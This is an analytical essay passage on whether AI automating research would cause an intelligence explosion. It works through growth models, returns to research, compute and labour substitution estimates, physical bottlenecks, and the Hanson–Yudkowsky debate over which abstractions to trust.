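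Their disagreement therefore depends on whether the *R* taken from human history would still hold for software researchers. The historical curve came from an industry that kept hiring. Yudkowsky imagines the whole economy running on the chips, so its workforce and research budgets also grow faster, and each 18 months of researcher time includes as much hiring as before. A company that moved a fixed team of engineers onto its chips would not have this growth, so it would progress more slowly than the equation implies.

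## Adding research effort and diminishing returns

How much more slowly the fixed team would progress depends on how much progress extra research adds and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Yudkowsky's model has no terms for these factors, though growth economists' models do. Hanson had also offered a growth model, but it contains less about research than the debate suggested.

### Hanson's economy of machine workers

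Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what would happen to growth, wages and population if computers could do human jobs. He had announced a first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), on a mailing list ten years before the debate. In the simplest model, output depends on general technology *T*, labour *L*, computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

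output = T × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson assumed this to rule out growth that keeps accelerating. He also assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and that the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year.

Labour is the number of people plus the number of machines that can replace them. At first such machines cost too much and nobody builds any. Once a machine can earn back its price, investors build as many as will pay. The supply of labour then depends on the price of computers instead of the birth rate, and labour's exponent of 0.25 moves over to computers. The steady growth rate, in percent a year, changes as follows:

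before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

after: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

The numerator of each fraction adds up the sources of growth, and the division accounts for output reinvested in capital. The world economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people kept a small group of jobs, worth 0.05 of labour's 0.25, it would double every 27 months.

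Hanson thought readers should not dismiss such growth out of hand, because his own projection from long-run economic history gave a median date of about 2025 for a shift to an economy that doubles every one to two years. He considered that date very uncertain, and the shift has not happened.

In these results the price of computers halves every two years, no matter who does the work. Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, in which general technology improves with everything the economy has ever produced and computers get cheaper as people gain experience with them (Wright's law). He chose the two exponents (0.23 and 0.89) to reproduce past growth. When he then let machines take over a small share of human work, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. The same change would have shortened it only to 14 years if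 technology had improved on a fixed schedule. When labour's exponent fell to 0.24, steady growth became impossible and the economy accelerated without end.

This sensitive result depends as much on the fitted exponents, which already put the economy close to the threshold, as on machines. Hanson left the variation out of the rest of the paper because he wanted conservative estimates.

Yudkowsky complained that the paper took Moore's law as given. He is therefore right about the main results, but not about the learning-by-doing variation, where computer prices respond to the machines. He also complained that the paper left out faster minds. Hanson answered that the simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers, how long they work, how fast they think and how well they are trained.

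The paper only partly supports him. It has no term for thinking speed, and it counts machines as a population, with wages and consumption per head. But the production equation gives the same output for a thousand machines as for five hundred that work twice as fast. Hanson could therefore have measured labour by the work done without changing his growth rates. The lack of researchers in the model is a more serious gap. Technology improves on a schedule, or as a by-product of ordinary production, so the model cannot show what happens when chip designers speed up.

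### Ten times as many or ten times as fast

Yudkowsky did not accept that a single quantity could represent both the number of researchers and their speed. He thought a hundred times as many people would achieve far less than the original group working for a hundred times as long. Research proceeds in rounds, each building on the best ideas from the last. More researchers may improve the best idea in each round, but faster researchers get through more rounds. Another reader replied that the economy has a huge number of separate problems, which more people can work on at the same time.

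In 2013, Yudkowsky returned to the subject and argued that some discoveries have to wait for others. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, for example. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and could have doubled that with difficulty, but it had not hired twice as many researchers to bring out chips twice as fast. He took this as a sign that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that had to follow the current ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

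Yudkowsky's best example of crowds scaling badly is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, and acknowledged that this weakened the evidence.

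In the debate he used the difference between speed and numbers to set a minimum on the progress that faster chips would bring. If new chips are a hundred times faster, their owner can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or mix the two. The owner will choose whatever gives the most progress, so the effect must be at least as large as that of speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number.

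The minimum holds only if the owner can choose more speed instead of more copies. Since about 2004, chips have improved much more by doing many things at once than by doing one thing faster, and parallel hardware is better suited to running extra copies. Yudkowsky answered that brains are highly parallel, so spreading one simulated brain over more processors should make it think faster. That works until every part that can run separately has its own processor. Beyond that point the owner can only add copies, so pure speed is no longer a lower bound.

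### An equation for research

A standard equation in growth economics has room for both the crowding of researchers and the difficulty of the problems. Write *A* for the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *L* for research effort:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, but if λ is 0.5, only about three times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder research gets as the technology improves. If β is 0.2, each doubling of *A* cuts the progress from a given effort by 13%.

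For *A* to keep growing at a steady rate, *L*^λ has to rise just fast enough to cancel the rise in *A*^β. If research effort grows by *n* percent a year, the technology then grows by

(λ/β) × n = r × n percent a year.

The ratio *r*, called the *returns to research*, is the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This holds because cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort when growth is steady.

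If machines do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and the research effort that hardware supports is proportional to *A*, then *A* can replace *L*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down, no matter how many machine researchers there are.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AIs that write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AIs on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the second doubling instead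 takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. In the equation, *r* is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
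|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 0.57 times as long | 2.5 days | 2.3 years |
| No diminishing returns | 0.5 times as long | 17 hours | 2.0 years |

The last row is Yudkowsky's researcher-time model. Diminishing returns as mild as *r* = 5 hardly change its forecast. But a modest increase in *r*, from 0.7 to 1.2, shortens the forecast from half a century to about six years.

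The equation also shows how much a fixed research staff delays divergence. If the whole economy runs on the chips, hiring speeds up too and cancels the growing difficulty, which gives the halving in the last row. A fixed team can offset the growing difficulty only by working faster. With β at 0.2, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the one before. If upgrades are continuous and the trend starts at eighteen months per doubling, the fixed team reaches the point of divergence after about 32 months, compared with 26 when hiring speeds up too.

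The threshold for accelerating growth also depends on whether researchers get faster or more numerous. Running a laboratory *s* times as fast multiplies its progress by *s*, with no penalty for crowding, so growth among researchers who get faster accelerates whenever β is below 1. If researchers only get more numerous, β has to be below λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, which makes β 0.625. Each doubling then takes 9% longer than the last if every improvement in the technology goes into extra copies, but 23% less time if it goes into speed.

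We can usually estimate only the ratio *r* from a record of human research. Research productivity could have fallen because later scientists mostly got in one another's way (a low λ) or because the problems got harder (a high β). If Yudkowsky is right that human institutions are more to blame for the fall than the problems are, β is smaller than it looks, and machines that think faster would gain more than the historical *r* implies.

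### The returns to chip research

Bloom and colleagues' chip data are enough to calculate *r*. Transistor counts grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, and the 18-fold rise in research effort comes to about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 5. The count of researchers is disputed, but changing it has a limited effect on *r*. An eightfold increase in effort would give 7, and a 25-fold increase about 4.6.

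In an earlier report, Davidson estimated *r* for computing hardware using the cost of computing power instead of the number of transistors. According to Forethought, he found that this cost had historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, it halved about five times per doubling between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be somewhat too high.

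The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold while chips improved more than a million-fold. On this evidence, if the number or speed of researchers had risen as much as chips improved, diminishing returns would have been far too weak to prevent acceleration.

One weakness of the estimate is that it ignores feedback already present in the record. Human engineers had better computers every year, which hid some of the growing difficulty. If the feedback strength was *f*, the true β is about 0.2 + *f*. Yudkowsky's guess of 0.012 for *f* makes almost no difference. A feedback strength of 0.5 would raise β to 0.7 and lower *r* to 1.4. Each doubling on machine research would then take 0.81 times as long as the last, instead of 0.57. A strength of 0.8 would bring *r* down to 1. So a forecaster who agrees with Jed that Intel's engineers depended heavily on their computers should expect a weaker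 acceleration when computers replace the engineers, because the engineers already had more of the benefit.

### The returns to software research

An AI that improves its own software doesn't have to wait for new chips, so Forethought asked what would happen if the hardware stayed fixed. Here *A* is how much useful thinking a given amount of hardware supports. It is difficult to measure, but one approach is to track how much less computing power newer software needs to match an old result. The research institute Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months.

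For *r*, a forecaster also has to know how fast research effort grew. Epoch used the number of researchers in each field. Forethought lists its central estimates:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its estimated *r* ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. At the low end, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and at the high end it takes a third less time, so even the best of these estimates is too uncertain to show whether growth would accelerate. A preliminary analysis at Epoch suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models. A headcount also doesn't measure changes in the quality of researchers. In addition, the image-recognition estimate is based on the compute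 needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute needed to use one.

Eth and Davidson first raised this estimate because better training is only one way to improve AI software. Laboratories also get more out of a trained model through fine-tuning, better prompts and surrounding programs, and these gains multiply the gains from training. Software progress also includes new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss. Each of these two additions might double *r*, which led Eth and Davidson to a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers had made all that progress with growing computing power and could run fewer new experiments on fixed hardware.

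These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the result is compatible with very different speeds of progress. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, then at *r* = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and four doublings take 15 months. At *r* = 2 the doublings get faster, and any number of them would take less than three and a half months in total.

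Even below the threshold, progress could be fast for a while, because automation would suddenly increase research effort before any feedback. Forethought estimated that a company able to train an AI that automates this research could run enough copies to match millions of top researchers, which might cut the doubling time of software from six months to one or two months. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in ten months, before progress slowed further. Eth and Davidson compared this with the yearly improvement of the leading systems at the time, which came from better hardware and higher spending as well as better software.

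The size of that first jump depends on λ. If effort rose a hundredfold, progress would be a hundred times as fast with λ at 1, but only ten times as fast with λ at 0.5. Forethought's curves do not include this crowding effect. The jump would also be smaller if the first capable AIs needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, since ten million copies would then replace only a few thousand people.

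### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that growth assumptions of this kind have little support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. His examples include chips, drugs and agriculture. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. Thorstad expects machine researchers to meet the same difficulty, because changing who does the research doesn't make the remaining discoveries easier. He also argues that even a mild decline in research productivity becomes very large after many rounds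 of self-improvement.

Thorstad is right that the decline in research productivity compounds, but research effort can compound too. With β at 0.2, ten doublings of the technology reduce the progress from a given amount of effort to a quarter of its initial level. If effort has grown in proportion to the technology, it is 1,024 times as large, so growth is 256 times as fast as at the start. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only when *r* is below 1, and *r* is near 5 in the chip data he cites. His drug figures look much worse, but they would be relevant to an intelligence explosion only if improving AI resembles finding drugs.

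The same confusion affects his criticism of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) models the speed of progress as research effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumed that a constant effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, which makes recalcitrance fall as capacity rises. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth. But the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling. The effort needed for each additional transistor fell more than 50,000-fold, because later doublings added so many more transistors. With the corrected hardware figures, Bostrom's model still produces growth that goes to infinity, only somewhat later.

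Thorstad also supports his conclusion by arguing that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Yudkowsky had listed the chess result himself. But how small these gains are depends on how performance is measured. In chess, a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

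The objection also matters less when extra computing power is used to run the same AI researchers faster or in greater numbers. Ten copies of a competent chip designer do about ten designers' work, apart from crowding, even if none of them is cleverer. The objection matters more for forecasts in which AIs become vastly more intelligent. If research effort rises only as *A* to the power φ (phi), acceleration requires φ × *r* to be above 1. This means φ must exceed 0.2 when *r* is 5, but about 0.7 when *r* is 1.4, so the objection matters much more for software forecasts than for chip forecasts.

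Thorstad's demand for evidence of *sustained* growth is harder to answer. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The singularity advocates Thorstad quotes have in mind machines a hundred to a thousand times more intelligent than people. If progress in *A* carried over fully into intelligence, reaching that level would take seven to ten doublings, and *r* would have to stay above 1 for most of them.

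Chips averaged an *r* of about 5 over more than twenty doublings, so returns can stay high for that long. The image-recognition record covers about thirteen doublings, but hardware grew throughout. Forethought accepts that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since a fixed amount of hardware can support only so much intelligence. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the human level. They argue that people were merely the first animals clever enough to do science, and they expect AI training to use far more computation than a human brain does in growing up. They add that the sooner AI can do all the research, the less of the possible improvement human researchers will have already made, and the more likely *r* is to be above 1 at that point.

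## Adding the steps that do not speed up

The *r* of about 5 for chip research comes from decades in which factories, laboratories and research budgets grew along with the number of engineers. Machine researchers could increase the amount of thinking much faster than anyone could add factories. Hardware has several *bottlenecks*, which are necessary steps or inputs that do not speed up when the researchers do.

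### What a new chip waits for

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020. Construction began in 2021, and volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement. The factory used a manufacturing process that TSMC was already running in Taiwan, so very little of the wait was for new research.

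Chip factories print the finest circuit patterns with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. The newest model costs roughly €350 million, and engineers spend months assembling and calibrating it at the customer's site. A running factory takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished advanced chips, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to see the effect on a working chip.

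The chipmaker also has to pay for the factory. A reader of *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected in 2008 that chip factories were so expensive, and Intel so dependent on the rest of the economy, that faster design would help only up to a point. If the buyers and investors remain human, unlike those in Yudkowsky's scenario, the company has to raise money from people who think at the usual speed, and sell enough chips from one factory to help pay for the next. Local opposition can also stop construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

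### The serial-step formula

Suppose a project takes ten months, of which researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for things to be built or tested. If they think ten times as fast, the six months shrink to 0.6 but the four months stay. The project now takes 4.6 months, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast,

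speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. With *f* at 0.6, faster thinking can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast. Yudkowsky's minds that think a million times as fast would finish only slightly sooner than minds that think ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky's allowance for slow sensors and manipulators only postpones the divergence, because he assumes these devices keep improving with the researchers' own time. A step that always takes the same number of calendar months has a different effect. The table uses the earlier example of chips that double in speed every 18 months, with researchers who move onto each new generation, and compares three assumptions about how much of the first 18 months is taken up by such fixed steps.

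| | Nothing fixed | 1 month fixed | 7.2 months fixed (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 9.5 months | 12.6 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 5.3 months | 9.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1 day | 1 month | 7.2 months |
| All ten doublings | 36 months | 44 months | 94 months |

Any fixed step, however short, prevents computing power from going to infinity in a finite time, but growth can still be fast. If the fixed steps take one month, computing power would eventually double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. Even if they take 7.2 months, it would eventually grow two and a half times as fast as under Moore's law. Anyone who argues that bottlenecks will keep progress slow therefore has to estimate how long the slow steps take.

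### When the slow steps can change

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow ones stay as they are. Engineers might redesign a slow step. If they cut the four months of waiting to two, the highest possible speed-up rises from 2.5 to 5.

Simulation changes the calculation differently, by replacing waiting with computing, which does get faster. Computers can take over part of process development, which Jed, the former Intel manager, treated as a fixed step. Suppose simulations that take two months at today's speeds replace two of the four months of experiments. If the simulations and the thinking both run ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 months, a 3.6-fold speedup. How many experiments simulation can replace depends on the physics. Engineers can trust simulations of materials they have already measured, but they have to make wafers to check simulations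 of new ones.

Companies can also overlap slow steps. If a factory takes four years to build and a company starts one every year, a new factory still opens every year. The formula then underestimates output. It is still right about learning, because nobody can apply lessons from running the first factory until it opens, and by then the company has committed to the next three designs.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The supply of AI chips can grow quickly even though factories take a long time to build, partly because manufacturers build many at once. They also switch existing factories to AI chips and improve the chips themselves. Switching will contribute less once most of the suitable factories have switched.

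### Three loops with different delays

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops according to what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms that run on existing chips. Testing an idea and training a model with it may take weeks or months. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. Manufacturing them adds at least the three months in the factory, and much longer if the design needs a new manufacturing process. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help to build more factories, or AI earns the money that pays for them. This currently takes years.

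The gains multiply, so software that is twice as efficient, running on twice as many chips that are each twice as fast, does eight times as much work. But the gains would arrive at different times. If software started to improve very quickly, its efficiency would probably double a few times before the number or speed of chips changed much. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on loops inside AI research partly because the wider economic loops are slower.

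For the near future, then, the time it takes to build factories is less important than whether software research can speed up with few additional chips. AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. According to another Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher could run a thousandth as many experiments.

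### Trading labour for computing power

How much that would hurt depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will increase its computing per researcher by σ percent. The company can easily replace one with the other if σ is high, but needs them in nearly fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, if σ is close to zero.

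Write *K* for research computing and *L* for research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The standard formula is

research effort = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constant *a* sets how much computing matters at the start. If *a* is 0.4, the first 1% of extra labour raises research effort by about 0.6%, unless σ is zero. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and computing doesn't.

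| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.89 | 3.7 | 31 | About 2,000 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 63 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 5.6 | 440 | No limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 repeats the results of the serial-step formula because the two formulas are identical at that value. Computing sets a ceiling on research effort when σ is below 1, but not when it is above 1. The ceiling is low only when σ is well below 1. At 0.89, a laboratory could increase its research effort a thousandfold before getting close to it.

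### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They first worked out how σ affects whether an intelligence explosion can happen when AI does the research and only software improves. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that *r* be above 1. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case even a fixed human staff would eventually set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

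Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, computing use and the rental price of chips. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, so they could estimate σ from how much more computing per employee the companies used as its relative price fell.

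The first model counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and computing can easily replace each other. The second counts experiments at nearly the size of the company's largest models, on the theory that researchers have to test ideas at that scale, and gives a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without additional large experiments.

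The same history gives opposite answers about whether computing can replace labour, depending on which price is used. A unit of computing got cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

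Whitfill and Wu point out that the first model has better data. But if that model were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have made no difference, and it made an enormous one. The second model also has a serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always one third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, but the second model depends on changes in that number. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

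The ratio is also doubtful for 2024 itself, since Epoch estimates experiments at nine times the final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either estimate of σ, but such a large disagreement is a reason to doubt that anyone knows how the ratio changed.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with other assumptions. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gave 2.30 and −0.01. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 implies a ceiling and their original estimate did not. The table suggests that their description is defensible, because for any increase in labour that a forecaster is likely to consider, 0.89 gives results much closer to those for 1 than to those for zero.

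In 2026 Whitfill and Wu, with Cunningham and colleagues, called the earlier findings inconclusive and proposed better tests. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but AI agents could replace some of the people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

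How companies divide their chips also provides some evidence about σ. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, but evidently found more machine labour worth having. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero unless OpenAI had been short of labour beforehand, but it is little guide to what would happen after another 100-fold increase in labour.

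### Code that does not ship

In ordinary software development, researchers have measured a speed-up that mostly disappears before the end of the process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed.

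The study covered three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code under supervision, and autonomous agents carry out a whole task on their own. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

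After code is written, people have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues fitted the constant-elasticity formula to the effects of autocomplete, applying it once at each stage from lines of code to releases. They found a σ of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the code has to pass through five more stages with the same amount of human effort.

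Interactive agents nevertheless raised releases by 20%. They also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer, so the limit for a tool that only writes code no longer applies. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later work.

Even the extra releases may not reach many users. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them.

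Developers might also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at two tools without AI. Activity also jumped when developers adopted these, but the jump faded within weeks, leaving no long-term rise for one tool and a 23% rise for the other. Interactive AI agents were still associated with 109% more commits after about half a year, so bias could explain some of the effect, but probably not most of it. Counting releases also misses improvements in quality, and the study leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

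The study is good evidence that a large gain in one task can lead to only a small gain in the final product, but it does not measure what share of AI research is slow. The delays it measures come mostly from people, whereas an AI laboratory may be waiting for computing time. It also covers tools that leave people in charge of the last steps, so it can't be used to estimate what would happen if machines did all of them.

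### The reply to bottleneck arguments

People and laboratories adapt to bottlenecks. When AI takes over some tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the tasks that remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives how much this helps. If AI can do a fraction α (alpha) of research tasks in unlimited amounts, and σ now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, research capacity can rise by a factor of at most

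1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

This holds for σ below 1. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is close to zero, everyone moves to the remaining 10%, and capacity can rise at most tenfold. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 100-fold. Raising α from 90% to 99% increases these limits to 100-fold and 10,000-fold. A forecaster who measures a bottleneck today and treats it as permanent may therefore be badly wrong if AI keeps learning to do more of the work. This argument applies to human bottlenecks such as code review, but not to a three-month wait for a wafer, which extra people cannot shorten.

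The best reply to the argument that computing will be a bottleneck is that researchers can choose which experiments to run. Today they run many because testing an idea on chips often costs less than paying people to think it through. If thinking cost almost nothing, they could plan each experiment far more carefully, drop those unlikely to teach them much, and learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. In their model, a fixed advantage like this does not remove the ceiling that computing sets. AI researchers would keep raising that ceiling if they kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

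Some improvements may show up only in full-size models, which would weaken this reply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest models 2.5 times as efficient. If the difference comes from ideas that help only large models, a laboratory without more chips would miss many of them, however carefully it chose its small experiments.

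## Deciding which abstraction to trust

Chip history fits several formulas equally well, and the data from AI companies support opposite conclusions about whether extra thought can replace experiments. A forecaster has to choose a model before the evidence settles such questions. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how to choose in 2008, Hanson preferred abstractions with a track record, while Yudkowsky was willing to trust a new one if it described the underlying causes.

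### Hanson's hammer

Yudkowsky had complained that some forecasters relied on surface similarities. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson replied that a similarity can be superficial for one purpose and important for another. For example, you need a hammer's length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost in recoil to work out how hard it hits, but you need its volume and mass to work out how awkward it is to carry in a tool kit. Texture and colour don't help with either, but they are what matters if you want to hang the hammer on a wall as decoration. Comparing it with a mask because their textures are similar is therefore shallow for the first two purposes and good for the third.

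So no abstraction is deep in itself, and we have to ask how useful it is for the question at hand. Hanson thought people were bad at judging this for abstractions they had just invented. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, he wrote that new theories are far too easy to generate, so people should show that a theory is useful on nearby cases, where we know a lot, before applying it to distant ones. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that they should be tested on many short-term questions that other methods also forecast. Similarly, someone who explains the great voids in the universe with a new kind of matter should say where we could find or make some of it nearby.

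Hanson considered the abstractions of growth economics vetted because thousands of researchers had spent decades applying them to other systems that grow by accumulating knowledge. Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving AI had no such history.

### Grouping things by their causes

Hanson grouped human brains, farming, industry and future machine minds together because each brought, or would bring, a sudden rise in growth. Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that people already rely on a causal story when they decide which cases belong together, and he thought that using one word for all four came close to assuming the conclusion.

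He found the same problem in the hammer example. Hanson had listed volume and mass as the features that matter for carrying a tool. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be very annoying to carry. Anyone who hears this adds shape to the list, because they picture trying to fit the pin into a tool kit. They use that picture of cause and effect to decide which features to compare.

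Yudkowsky distinguished between boundaries that people draw around things that look alike and *causal boundaries*, which they draw by working out how things behave. You could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that he is human and it has killed other humans. You could also predict it from the fact that coniine, a poison in hemlock, interferes with signals from nerves to muscles, and Socrates' body chemistry makes him vulnerable to it. The second prediction would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky thought causal models could predict unprecedented things in this way, as long as they consist of familiar parts in a new arrangement.

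One reader objected that the comparison was unfair, because a five-year-old might make the first argument and a graduate the second. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's own main concept, the "optimization process", was as broad as Hanson's groups, since it covers natural selection, human thought and AI.

The hemlock example also depends more on vetting than Yudkowsky acknowledged. We trust the chemical prediction because chemists have tested how such molecules behave in many other settings. His method relies on tests of an event's parts instead of the whole event. Some parts of an intelligence explosion are well understood, such as how long a wafer takes to pass through a factory, but others are not, such as how much progress a tenfold increase in thinking speed would bring.

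### Inside and outside views

An *inside view* predicts an outcome from the details of the case. An *outside view* ignores most of those details and uses the record of similar cases. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky divided problems into three kinds by which view works best.

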